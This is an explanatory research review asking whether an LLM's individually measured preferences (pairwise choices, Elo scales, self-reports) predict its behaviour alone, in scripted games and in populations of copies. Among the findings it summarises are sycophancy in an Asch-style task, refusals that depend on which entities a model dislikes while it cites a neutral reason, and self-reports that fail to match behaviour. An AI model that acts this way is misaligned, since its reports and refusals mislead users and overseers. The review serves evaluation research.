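# Do a language model's individually measured preferences predict what it does in a population?

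## What is measured on one model, and what would it mean to predict a population?

A large language model, a program that produces text, usually picks one of two options more often than the other when given the same choice many times. Researchers call this leaning a preference. They measure preferences to check whether training gave a model the values its developers intended, to find out which tasks it will avoid or do badly, and sometimes because they think a model's preferences could matter morally. In almost all of these measurements, they question a single copy of the model on its own. But companies have begun to run many copies together, with each copy reading what the others have written. Most evidence that a model is safe comes from testing it alone, so it matters in practice whether observing one copy helps predict what a group will do.

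Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between A and B a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and it picks A eighty times. She then starts fifty copies of the model. Each copy is an agent, a running instance that receives information and makes choices. The copies form a population because each agent's choices become part of what the others see. If the agents choose repeatedly, will they settle on A?

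De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran something close to this with fifty copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B. At each step, a randomly picked agent saw a list of the other forty-nine with the opinion each supported, then named the one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree with one another. On the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", populations that started evenly split consistently moved to the first opinion. Populations that started with 45 agents on the second opinion and 5 on the first nearly always ended on the second, and from intermediate starts some runs ended on the first and others on the second. The starting split didn't affect the outcome for every pair or every model. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels",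 the same model always ended on renewable energy, and Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed no dependence on the starting split even for the gender pair.

This experiment doesn't fully answer the question, because De Marzo and colleagues estimated the model's bias from agents that were already looking at a list of peers. It therefore compares populations with other populations, not with an agent on its own. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did measure lone agents, using a game that rewards two agents for naming the same word. They recorded which word an agent favours before it interacts with others (its individual bias) and compared it with the word on which simulated populations converged. A lone Llama 3.1 70B agent leans toward "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more converged on "gay".

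The models sometimes settle on A and sometimes don't. To say when they will, we need to be clear about what the preference score from a single model measures and what it should predict.

### Three ways to measure a preference

Elicitation is any procedure for measuring a model's preferences outside the setting one wants to predict. The easiest procedure is to ask the model. This gives a stated preference, which is what the model says it prefers when nothing follows from its answer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures stated preferences by giving a model two descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asking "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model is told to answer with only the letter A or B.

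A revealed preference is one that researchers infer from choices whose consequences the model then faces. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offer a model two batches of the same work, say 20 or 40 temperatures to convert from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and tell it to name its choice on the first line and then complete that batch. They object to the use of "revealed" by Gu, Wang and Han (2025), who told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and asked whether it would switch the track. That scenario was hypothetical, so the model did not face the consequences of its choice.

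Wang and colleagues compare their design to experiments in behavioral economics in which people get what they choose, though they grant that the stake here is the task itself and not money. The analogy is open to doubt, because it is unclear how much of a consequence it is for a program to convert some extra temperatures. Even if the analogy fails, the design leaves the model less room to give one answer and do another, because the choice and the behavior come in the same reply.

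The third procedure fits a scale to many pairwise choices, stated or revealed, giving each option one number. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model sees two Quora-style questions, picks the one it would prefer to answer, and answers it. It does this for 900 pairs built from 200 questions. The researchers then look for the 200 numbers that best reproduce the 900 choices. The scale summarizes the choices, so any flaws in them carry over to it. The three procedures can also give conflicting results for the same model, even when it is tested alone.

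### How a scale comes out of pairwise choices

The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo documented it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set it out, every option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing one option over another is its share of the two strengths added together. Write *a* for the strength of A and *b* for the strength of B:

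P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

If *a* is three times *b*, the model should choose A three times out of four. Only the ratio matters, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the ratio into a difference. The Elo scale, which chess players know from their ratings, is the same logarithm in other units: take the natural logarithm of the strength and multiply by 400/ln 10, or about 174. A gap of D Elo points between A and B then means

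P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 600 points, D/400 is 1.5, and 10 to the power −1.5 is about 0.032. The probability is 1/1.032, or 97%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of zero gives an even chance. Wang and colleagues typically found more than 600 points between the question category a model liked best and the one it liked least, so these preferences are strong.

The formula gives A the same strength whatever else is in the prompt, including what other agents chose. A researcher can add terms for those choices but then has to measure them, which a solo test can't do because it contains no other agents.

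### What the fitted scales have found

Mazeika and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made this way of studying models prominent. They collected choices over 500 outcomes from 23 models, presenting pairs in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. In place of Bradley–Terry they fitted a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome has a bell curve of possible utilities and the agent picks whichever outcome happens to draw the higher value. (Hamilton and colleagues note that the standard versions of the two models usually give very similar fits.)

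A scale only makes sense if the model's choices are reasonably consistent. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest, and that the fitted utilities reproduced larger models' choices more accurately. The scales also implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference the model may deny when asked directly.

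One of their tests comes close to prediction. They asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities did transfer from one question format to another. How strong this result is depends on how many options each question had and how obvious the favourite was. The fire was also hypothetical, and the model answered alone rather than in a population.

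Wang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when models have to carry out what they choose. They used 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides the batches of work and the questions, they used 180 tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work drawn from 44 occupations. Each model chose one task from each of 720 pairs and began working on it. To save money, the researchers cut the GDPval replies off at 300 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The models did not know about the cutoff in advance, so it should not have affected their choices.

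The models had strong preferences, some of them odd. Nearly every model most preferred the questions that the researchers had reverse-engineered from what models write when free to write anything. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. Among the GDPval tasks, models preferred those from professional and technical services most and those from real estate least. More capable models had stronger preferences. They also produced fewer cycles on the Quora-style questions, where the correlation between capability and the chance of a cycle was −0.67.

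Position bias, the tendency to pick an option because it is listed first or second, may have affected that last figure. Wang and colleagues included a separate term for this bias in their Bradley–Terry fit, so it doesn't distort the scores, but they counted cycles from the raw choices. The bias was very large in some models. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two GDPval tasks by 964 Elo points, which is odds of 257 to 1 when its scores for the two tasks are equal. Models that always or sometimes reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points on GDPval against 417 for the others. When Wang and colleagues dropped the models whose position bias reached 200 points, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60. On GDPval it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero.

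They prefer the unfiltered numbers because they consider a choice that flips with the order incoherent, whatever the cause. That is fair as a statement about coherence, but the cause matters a good deal for prediction. An agent in a population often reads its options and its peers' choices as a list. If order alone can move the agent by hundreds of points, the layout of that list can affect the experiment's result. De Marzo and colleagues shuffled their list of agents at every step for this reason.

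Wang and colleagues tested how far different models share preferences by comparing rankings for every pair of models, on a measure where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for the ten categories of question and 0.63 for single questions. It was lower for the GDPval tasks, at 0.53 by economic sector and 0.46 by task, and several pairs of models hardly agreed. In a homogeneous population, where every agent runs on the same model, one preference scale describes all the agents before they interact, but a mixed population needs several, and more of them for agentic work than for answering questions.

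### Four things one might want to predict

Suppose a model picks A in 60% of solo trials, and fifty copies of it, averaged over many runs, also choose A 60% of the time. The solo rate matches the population average exactly, but it doesn't determine how the copies split in each run. Every run could end with 30 copies choosing A and 20 choosing B, or 60% of runs could end with all fifty choosing A and the other 40% with all fifty choosing B. The difference matters to anyone affected by the outcome of a single run.

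"Predicting the population" can therefore mean predicting any of four things. The first is an agent's next choice, given what it has just seen. The second is the average choice, which is the share of all choices that go to A across agents and runs. The third is the outcome, which is the state where a run settles. The fourth is how often the population reaches that outcome over repeated runs from the same start. A measurement that predicts one of these may not predict the others. It can match the average without helping to predict any particular run, as in the example above. It can also predict most single choices correctly and still miss the outcome, if the few it gets wrong come early and other choices follow them.

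Simulations by Flint and colleagues show the difference between predicting which outcome is more likely and predicting how often it occurs. GPT-4o agents that have to coordinate on either "White" or "African" show no individual bias between the two words, but populations of them favor "African". At four increasing population sizes, the share of runs that converged on "African" was 0.626, 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00. Flint and colleagues call this a collective bias, meaning that whole populations settle on one option more often than on an equally good one. The solo measurement gave no reason to predict that "African" would be more likely, and predicting how often it would occur also required knowing the number of agents. Measuring such frequencies requires rerunning the same setting many times. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares 13 models this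 way, using replicated worlds to relate the susceptibility of single agents to the whole spread of collective results.

### When does a measurement count as a prediction?

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the standard procedure for validating psychological tests, such as aptitude tests. Psychologists give the test, independently measure the outcome of interest in the same subjects, and compute the correlation. When they measure the outcome after the test, the result is evidence of predictive validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to AI evaluation, where it means that a score predicts performance in deployment. For preferences, predictive validity is the degree to which a measurement predicts behavior it was not fitted to.

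An independent measurement must come from a model that has not seen its peers' opinions. A bias that researchers estimate from agents already reading those opinions may predict the population very well, but it does not measure a model on its own. When researchers test a prediction, fifty agents that react to one another count as one outcome, so a study with one pair of options and one run has a sample size of one.

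A forecast also has to do better than simple baselines. The weakest is a coin toss. A better one is to guess that whichever option starts ahead will win, which requires no measurement of preferences. For Gemma's populations, that guess is right about the gender pair when 45 of the 50 agents start on the less favoured side, but wrong about renewable energy from the same kind of start. Guessing that the favoured option always wins is wrong in the first case and right in the second. Neither rule is right in both cases, so a forecaster needs to know how strong the bias is and how strongly the agents respond to each other.

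Another model's preferences are a less obvious baseline. If rankings of question types correlate at 0.79 between models, a scale fitted to one model could predict much of what a scale fitted to another can. A study that claims to have learned something from measuring a particular model should predict more accurately with that model's scale than with another model's.

Another forecast treats the agents as if they never interacted. If 50 independent copies of a model each had a 60% chance of choosing A, a majority would choose A in about 90% of runs. Social influence is therefore not needed to explain majorities for A in 90% of real runs, but it would be needed to explain unanimity, which independent copies would almost never reach.

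### Why perfect measurement may not be enough

A forecast of what a population will do can fail even when each member is measured well, with enough trials, an unbiased prompt, and a model that does what it says. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

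If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51.

Suppose we privately asked each person in that square whether they would riot if nobody else did, and everyone answered truthfully. In both crowds, one person would say yes and 99 would say no, yet one crowd ends up with 100 rioters and the other with 1. We could predict both outcomes if we knew everyone's threshold, because the share of people rioting at each step is the share whose thresholds were met by the number rioting at the previous step. The solo test fails because it measures only what people would do when nobody else is rioting, while the outcome also depends on what they would do at every other riot size.

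Better questions don't fully solve this if the researcher then averages the answers. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve, keeping the mean at 25 while he widened the spread. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. In another case, he supposed that crowds of 100 gather at random from a large city with evenly spread thresholds. Just over half of these crowds ended with one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds. He concluded that preferences are in most cases necessary but not sufficient to explain what a group does, and that one also needs a model of how they combine.

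The example applies only partly to copies of a language model. In a homogeneous population, all agents share one response function, the probability of each choice given what an agent has seen others do, so no single agent can differ from the rest by having threshold 2. But each agent samples its answers with some randomness, and each may have seen different partners or a different moment in the run. These differences can be enough to change the outcome. Flint and colleagues found that in small populations, random fluctuations in the first few rounds largely determine which word everyone ends up using.

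## Do measured preferences predict what the same model does alone?

Granovetter's crowds answered truthfully, and the forecast failed only because nobody had asked how each person would react to others. A language model's answers may be a poor guide to what it does even alone. Researchers can check this without building a population by measuring a model's preferences in one setting and seeing whether they match what it does in another. If a measurement can't predict what the model does alone in a second task, there is little reason to trust it for a group, where each agent also has to deal with its peers.

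### How much the answer depends on the question

Two measurements of a model's preferences agree well when the questions are nearly the same. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed frontier models. They asked each model which it preferred in all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities a user might donate to, and repeated this five times. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. The models could also alphabetize the entities almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the rankings weren't arbitrary.

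Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, checked consistency another way. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models over outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality or enacting a policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type. Because those choices had the same format as the ones used in the fit, the result shows that a model answers this kind of question consistently, but not whether the ranking affects anything else it does.

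The agreement becomes fragile when one question is abstract and the other describes a situation. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of values in the abstract. Then they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each possible action favours some values over others, and ranked the values again from those choices. (They call the second ranking "revealed", although the dilemmas are hypothetical.)

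When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and the match generally improved across models. When the researchers also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

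A forced answer counts the same whether the model strongly favours one value or barely leans toward it, so a ranking built from forced answers mixes firm preferences with nearly random choices. Dropping the undecided answers removes the weak preferences, but in the dilemmas some models chose the neutral option almost every time, which left too few choices to rank 16 values. A researcher could therefore report that the same model follows its stated values or that it ignores them, depending on which answers she allows.

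Which version is the better guide depends on whether the agent will be able to hedge later. Forced choices are the closer comparison for an agent that must name one of two words in a coordination game, but less so for an assistant that writes freely. Reminding a model of its values doesn't reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and repeated the dilemmas. The match between ranking and choices improved a little for a few models and got worse for many, including the Claude models.

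Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured how far a choice moves between a general principle and particular scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and estimated how often a model endorses a principle. They then counted how often it chose in line with that principle in related scenarios and took the difference:

D = |P(principle, given the scenario) − P(principle)|

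If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the paraphrases but follows it in 50% of the scenarios, D is 0.4. The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, though it chose sides in the scenarios.

Some of these shifts are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In an imaginary driving scenario, it chose to swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two. Accepting one death to save five doesn't commit it to accepting two. Another general question is about whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is given the role of Peter or Kate and has to say whom it likes. A belief about people in general needn't determine one person's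 preference. The averages therefore combine real instability with pairs of questions that were about different things.

### Advice follows preferences closely

Slama and colleagues then tested whether their rankings predicted behavior in separate conversations, without telling the models to act on their preferences. In one test, a user asks which of two of the entities should get a donation. The correlation between the preference ranking and the donation ranking was between 0.94 and 0.98 in all five models.

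That is higher than the agreement between the two ways of measuring the preference itself, probably because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and both tests used pairs. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were somewhat lower, at 0.80 to 0.91. To reduce refusals, Slama and colleagues also acknowledged in the prompt for pairs that the decision was subjective. They note that this may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

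They also studied refusals by removing the prompting techniques that had discouraged them and counting how many attempts it took to get a valid answer, up to a limit of 100. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. When a model disliked both entities in a pair, it refused even more often than its dislike of each one would suggest. For three of the models, the reasons given also depended on the entities. These models called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their favourite entities, but in only 51% to 61% of those involving the entities they liked least. A user who got a refusal about a disliked entity could not know that the model's ranking had made it more likely.

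### Accuracy and effort mostly don't

The results were much weaker in a test of whether preferences affect how well a model performs. Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about passages. They told the model that it was helping a user in a competition, and that correct answers would let the user donate the winnings to a named entity. If preferences affect performance, the model should be more accurate when the money goes to an entity it prefers.

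Two of the five models answered more accurately for entities they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Two showed no relation. The fifth, Model D, tended to do worse for entities it liked, and this result was statistically significant on one of the two sets of questions. Even the positive effects were tiny. The model with the 0.64 correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for one end of its ranking and 89.5% for the other, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation can be high even when accuracy hardly rises, because it measures whether accuracy rises in the same order as preference.

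Refusals on BoolQ were also inconsistent. Two of the models never refused. Model C refused more for entities it liked less, as it had with donation advice. Model D refused more for entities it liked more, the reverse of what it did when giving donation advice.

Slama and colleagues then tried longer tasks in which the model used tools: 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Each model worked on behalf of its five most and five least preferred entities. They found no significant differences. They warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small effect, and an effect the size of the one on BoolQ would have been hard to detect.

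Zhou and Ackerman's experiment makes the weak result harder to attribute to chance. They had seven models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote every piece twice for a supposed competition. If the piece won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's utility ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then compared the two versions in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided which was better.

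The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays produced one. The models wrote no better when told they could save 1,000 lives than when told they were in a competition with nothing at stake.

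A result like this could also arise if the models couldn't vary the quality of their writing, if they were already writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman ran the same tasks with the same judging procedure and kept the promised outcome fixed (money for a children's hospital), but added a plain appeal to one version stressing how much the competition mattered and how good the work had to be. If any of these explanations were right, the version with the appeal should also have won about half the time. It won 76.8%, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could improve their work and the judges could detect the improvement. The appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. The check is weakest for translation, where the version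 with the appeal won 62% of comparisons and the appeal reliably helped only four of the seven models.

The appeal doesn't rule out that the models ignored the sentence about the sponsor, but Zhou and Ackerman have evidence against this too. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written with no sponsor, even after they removed refusals. The models evidently took in what the money was for. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and didn't take them from the utility rankings. The result therefore shows that a consequence can affect quality, but not that the measured utilities determine which consequences do.

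The confidence interval rules out a large effect, but not one as small as Slama and colleagues found on BoolQ. The sponsor was fictional, and a model may treat a promise in a prompt as part of the exercise. That objection applies equally to the choices used to estimate the utilities, since those outcomes were also hypothetical. It applies less to Wang and colleagues' procedure, where the model has to do the work it picks, but Zhou and Ackerman did not test preferences measured that way.

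Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why a consistent ranking might have so little effect on performance. Developers train models hard to be helpful, and this training could override a preference that would otherwise matter. Or the ranking could reflect associations picked up from text, which are enough to answer a question about preferences but don't work as goals. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for safety. A preference suppressed by training might still affect behaviour when being helpful doesn't clearly favour one course of action, while there is less reason to expect this of an association.

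### Can a model say how it will decide?

So far the measurement has been a ranking of outcomes. A researcher could instead ask the model about the decision itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with simplified medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The model can diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. A false alarm has one cost, a missed illness another, and deferring a third. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected costs are

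- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, and the patient has a 30% chance of being ill. The average penalty is then 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for deferring were 0.9, the model should diagnose illness.

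Yamin and colleagues asked four models for the probability in each case and, separately, for a decision. They inferred the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the model what costs it would use. The reported costs matched between 24% and 60% of the decisions, while the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. Picking one of the three options at random would match a third. The costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched less than that, even when Yamin and colleagues asked about the specific case.

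This comparison is biased toward the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions used in the comparison. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit by setting the cost of deferral near zero. For Llama 4 Scout, the inferred costs have an advantage of only 0.9 percentage points (61.3%, against 60.4% for the costs it reported case by case).

A better test is whether the inferred costs predict what happens after someone changes the prompt. Yamin and colleagues used them to forecast how much a new instruction would improve a model's decisions. The correlation between forecast and actual improvement was 0.56 when the instruction told the model which costs to apply. It was −0.26 when the instruction supplied the correct probability of illness, so larger forecast improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. Refitting the costs after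 the change raised the correlations to 0.91 and 0.75, but refitting requires the decisions one wanted to forecast.

The forecast failed because stating a probability in the prompt did more than inform the model. It also made models more decisive, as if deferring carried a larger penalty, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. A preference inferred from many choices under one prompt can therefore shift when the researcher adds one number to that prompt, and an agent in a population reads new text before every choice.

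In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked when a model's description of itself predicts its behavior. Several of the same researchers had found in an earlier study, *The Personality Illusion*, that models' self-reported personality traits did not reliably predict their behavior. But those traits are very broad, and even in people they predict particular actions only weakly. Kocielnik and colleagues compared questions about broad traits, such as whether the model sees itself as cautious, with questions about one specific behavior, such as whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

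The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks. One was a risky card game, another measured honesty about the model's confidence, and a third measured implicit bias through word associations. The fourth measured sycophancy with a task based on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave their judgement after hearing a group agree on a wrong answer. They ran each model under 54 conditions, varying the randomness of its replies, its system prompt and the policy described in the questions. The correlations show whether a model displays more of a tendency in the conditions where it reports more of it.

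When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the card game, honesty and sycophancy, about the same as researchers find in people. The best personality traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the same tasks, indistinguishable from zero. Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the questions and the task into separate conversations. The last two columns below show how well a model's answers in one arrangement correlated with its answers in the other, and the same for its behavior.

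| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Self-report repeats | Behavior repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' self-descriptions no longer predicted their behavior. The models described themselves in much the same way as before, but their behavior no longer followed the same pattern across conditions. In several models the pattern nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two arrangements for Qwen 235B. The questionnaire had been influencing the behavior it appeared to predict, because a model that has just answered questions about a policy tends to go along with that policy while the answers are still in its context.

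By a standard formula in psychology, the correlation between two measures can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For honesty this limit is √(0.81 × 0.45), or about 0.60, and the observed correlation was 0.53. For sycophancy the limit is zero. The calculation is rough, because the two arrangements differ in whether a questionnaire came first and so aren't true repeats. Still, it suggests that better questions would improve the prediction little for honesty and not at all for sycophancy, where there was no stable behavior to predict. In the card game the limit is about 0.31, well above the observed 0.12, so the questions may also be limiting the prediction there.

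In tests of implicit bias, models behaved almost perfectly repeatably, but those that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this negative relation because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, although the relation in people is usually weakly positive. A forecaster who knew about the reversal could still use the self-reports, but taking them at face value would produce reliably wrong predictions.

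The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable, but didn't restore the relation in any model that had lost it.

### Does a closer match explain the results?

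Psychologists faced a similar puzzle in the 1970s, when people's attitudes often seemed to predict little of what they did. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that many studies had compared attitudes and behaviors that didn't match. They described an attitude or a behavior by four elements: the action, its target, the context and the time. After reviewing the research, they concluded that attitudes predict behavior strongly only when at least the target and the action correspond. Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* illustrates this with data from 1979, in which women's use of the Pill correlated with their attitudes toward taking it but not with their general attitudes toward birth control.

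This explains much of the evidence from language models. Slama and colleagues found the highest correlations when the model chose between the same entities in the same format, lower ones when it divided up money, and still lower ones when the behavior was refusing to answer. The correlations were small or inconsistent when the action was reading a passage correctly. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the target stays the same because the utilities and the incentives concern the same outcomes, but the action changes from choosing an outcome to writing well. Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately varied the match, and the specific questions were far better predictors than the broad ones. The principle also explains some of the deviations that Gu and colleagues found, because a question about what people want in a partner has a different target from a question about what Kate wants.

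Two results fit this principle less well. Mahajan and colleagues found that models' answers to abstract questions agreed better with their choices in dilemmas when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers than when both tests offered the same options. Making the tests more alike reduced the agreement because it left too few choices to compare, so a measurement has to be precise as well as relevant. Yamin and colleagues asked models about the costs in the very case they were deciding, and the answers still described the decisions badly. This may be because naming a cost is a different action from making a diagnosis. But if researchers can explain every failed prediction afterwards as a mismatch between tasks, no result can disprove the principle. It is testable only if they say beforehand how closely the tasks match.

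The sycophancy result shows that matching the target and action is not always enough. The questions concerned the same behavior as the task, but the relation disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. This is consistent with Ajzen and Fishbein's conclusion, because they claimed only that strong relations don't occur without a match. For a language model, the context seems to need to match as well, unless the behavior varies little between contexts.

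A researcher who wants to forecast a population can match the target and the action fairly easily by making a lone agent choose between the same two options in the same words, but she can't match the context, because the lone agent has no peers. That difference can change the agent's choice, as in one of Gu and colleagues' examples. GPT-4.1 said that people choosing a partner follow their own preferences over social norms. When told that it was Peter, it preferred Flora, who was very attractive, to Veronica, who earned more. The researchers then added a list of whom other people liked, which mostly went against Peter's expected taste, and GPT-4.1 chose Veronica.

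## Do they still predict when the result depends on another player?

The simplest way to make an agent's result depend on another player is to pair it with one scripted partner. The researcher can then tell the agent the script, whereas in a population each agent has to work out what the others will do. If a preference measured on a lone model fails to predict its choices even with a scripted partner, it is unlikely to do better when the other players are models too.

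*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports probably the most direct test of this so far. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B 15 preference tests and, in separate conversations, had them play three games. They then described both sets of choices with the same few numbers and checked whether the numbers matched.

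### The tests and the games

The 15 tests have 220 choices in total. In six of the tests, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. One of these has it choose between two splits 39 times. Another, the Slider Measure, has it pick one of nine splits in each of six questions. Psychologists use the Slider Measure to measure social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. In most of the other nine tests, the model chooses between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment, such as money for an environmental organization or the retirement of EU emission permits. Ten of the 15 tests come from earlier research, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five.

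The games last one to five rounds. In each round, every player receives ten tokens and picks a whole number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Part of each contributed token comes back to the player who gave it, and the partner receives a further amount. Together the two amounts exceed one token, so contributing costs the giver something but raises the total.
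- In the collective-risk game, the players contribute toward a threshold. If they fall short, a lottery may destroy some or all of what they kept.
- In the common-pool game, the number is the effort a player puts into extracting from a shared stock. Each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises, and the stock collapses if the players drain it too far.

Each game also has an environmental score that never adds to anyone's earnings. Abels and colleagues varied the stakes, the number of rounds and the players' starting wealth across 500 scenarios per game.

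The partner follows a fixed rule, which the prompt states. It might contribute the same amount every round, copy the agent's previous choice, or contribute nothing for one round after the agent gives less than five. If the agent didn't know the rule, a low contribution could mean either that it cares only about itself or that it wrongly expects the partner to give nothing.

### Separating what an agent wants from how well it chooses

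Abels and colleagues assume that an agent values an outcome by four things: its own total earnings X, the partner's total earnings Y, the gap between them, and the environmental score E. In slightly simplified notation, the utility is

U = (1/10) × { m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE }

The weights *m*, *q* and *e* stand for money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative *q* means the agent likes inequality. The number *a*, which Abels and colleagues call altruism, is the partner's share of the money weight. At *a* = 0 only the agent's own earnings count, at *a* = 1 only the partner's count, and at *a* = 0.5 both count equally.

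An agent may also choose badly given what it wants, so the Preference-Behavior Model, as they call it, adds a rule for turning values into choices:

P(choice) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(looking ahead) + ω × P(this round only)] + ε/n

The agent lapses with probability ε, picking one of the *n* options at random. Otherwise, it considers only the current round with probability ω and looks ahead to the end of the game the rest of the time, possibly discounting later rounds. Under either kind of planning, a precision parameter sets how strongly it favors better options, and another parameter captures any tendency to repeat the previous choice. The preference tests have no later rounds, so the researchers fitted only the weights, precision and lapse rate for those tests.

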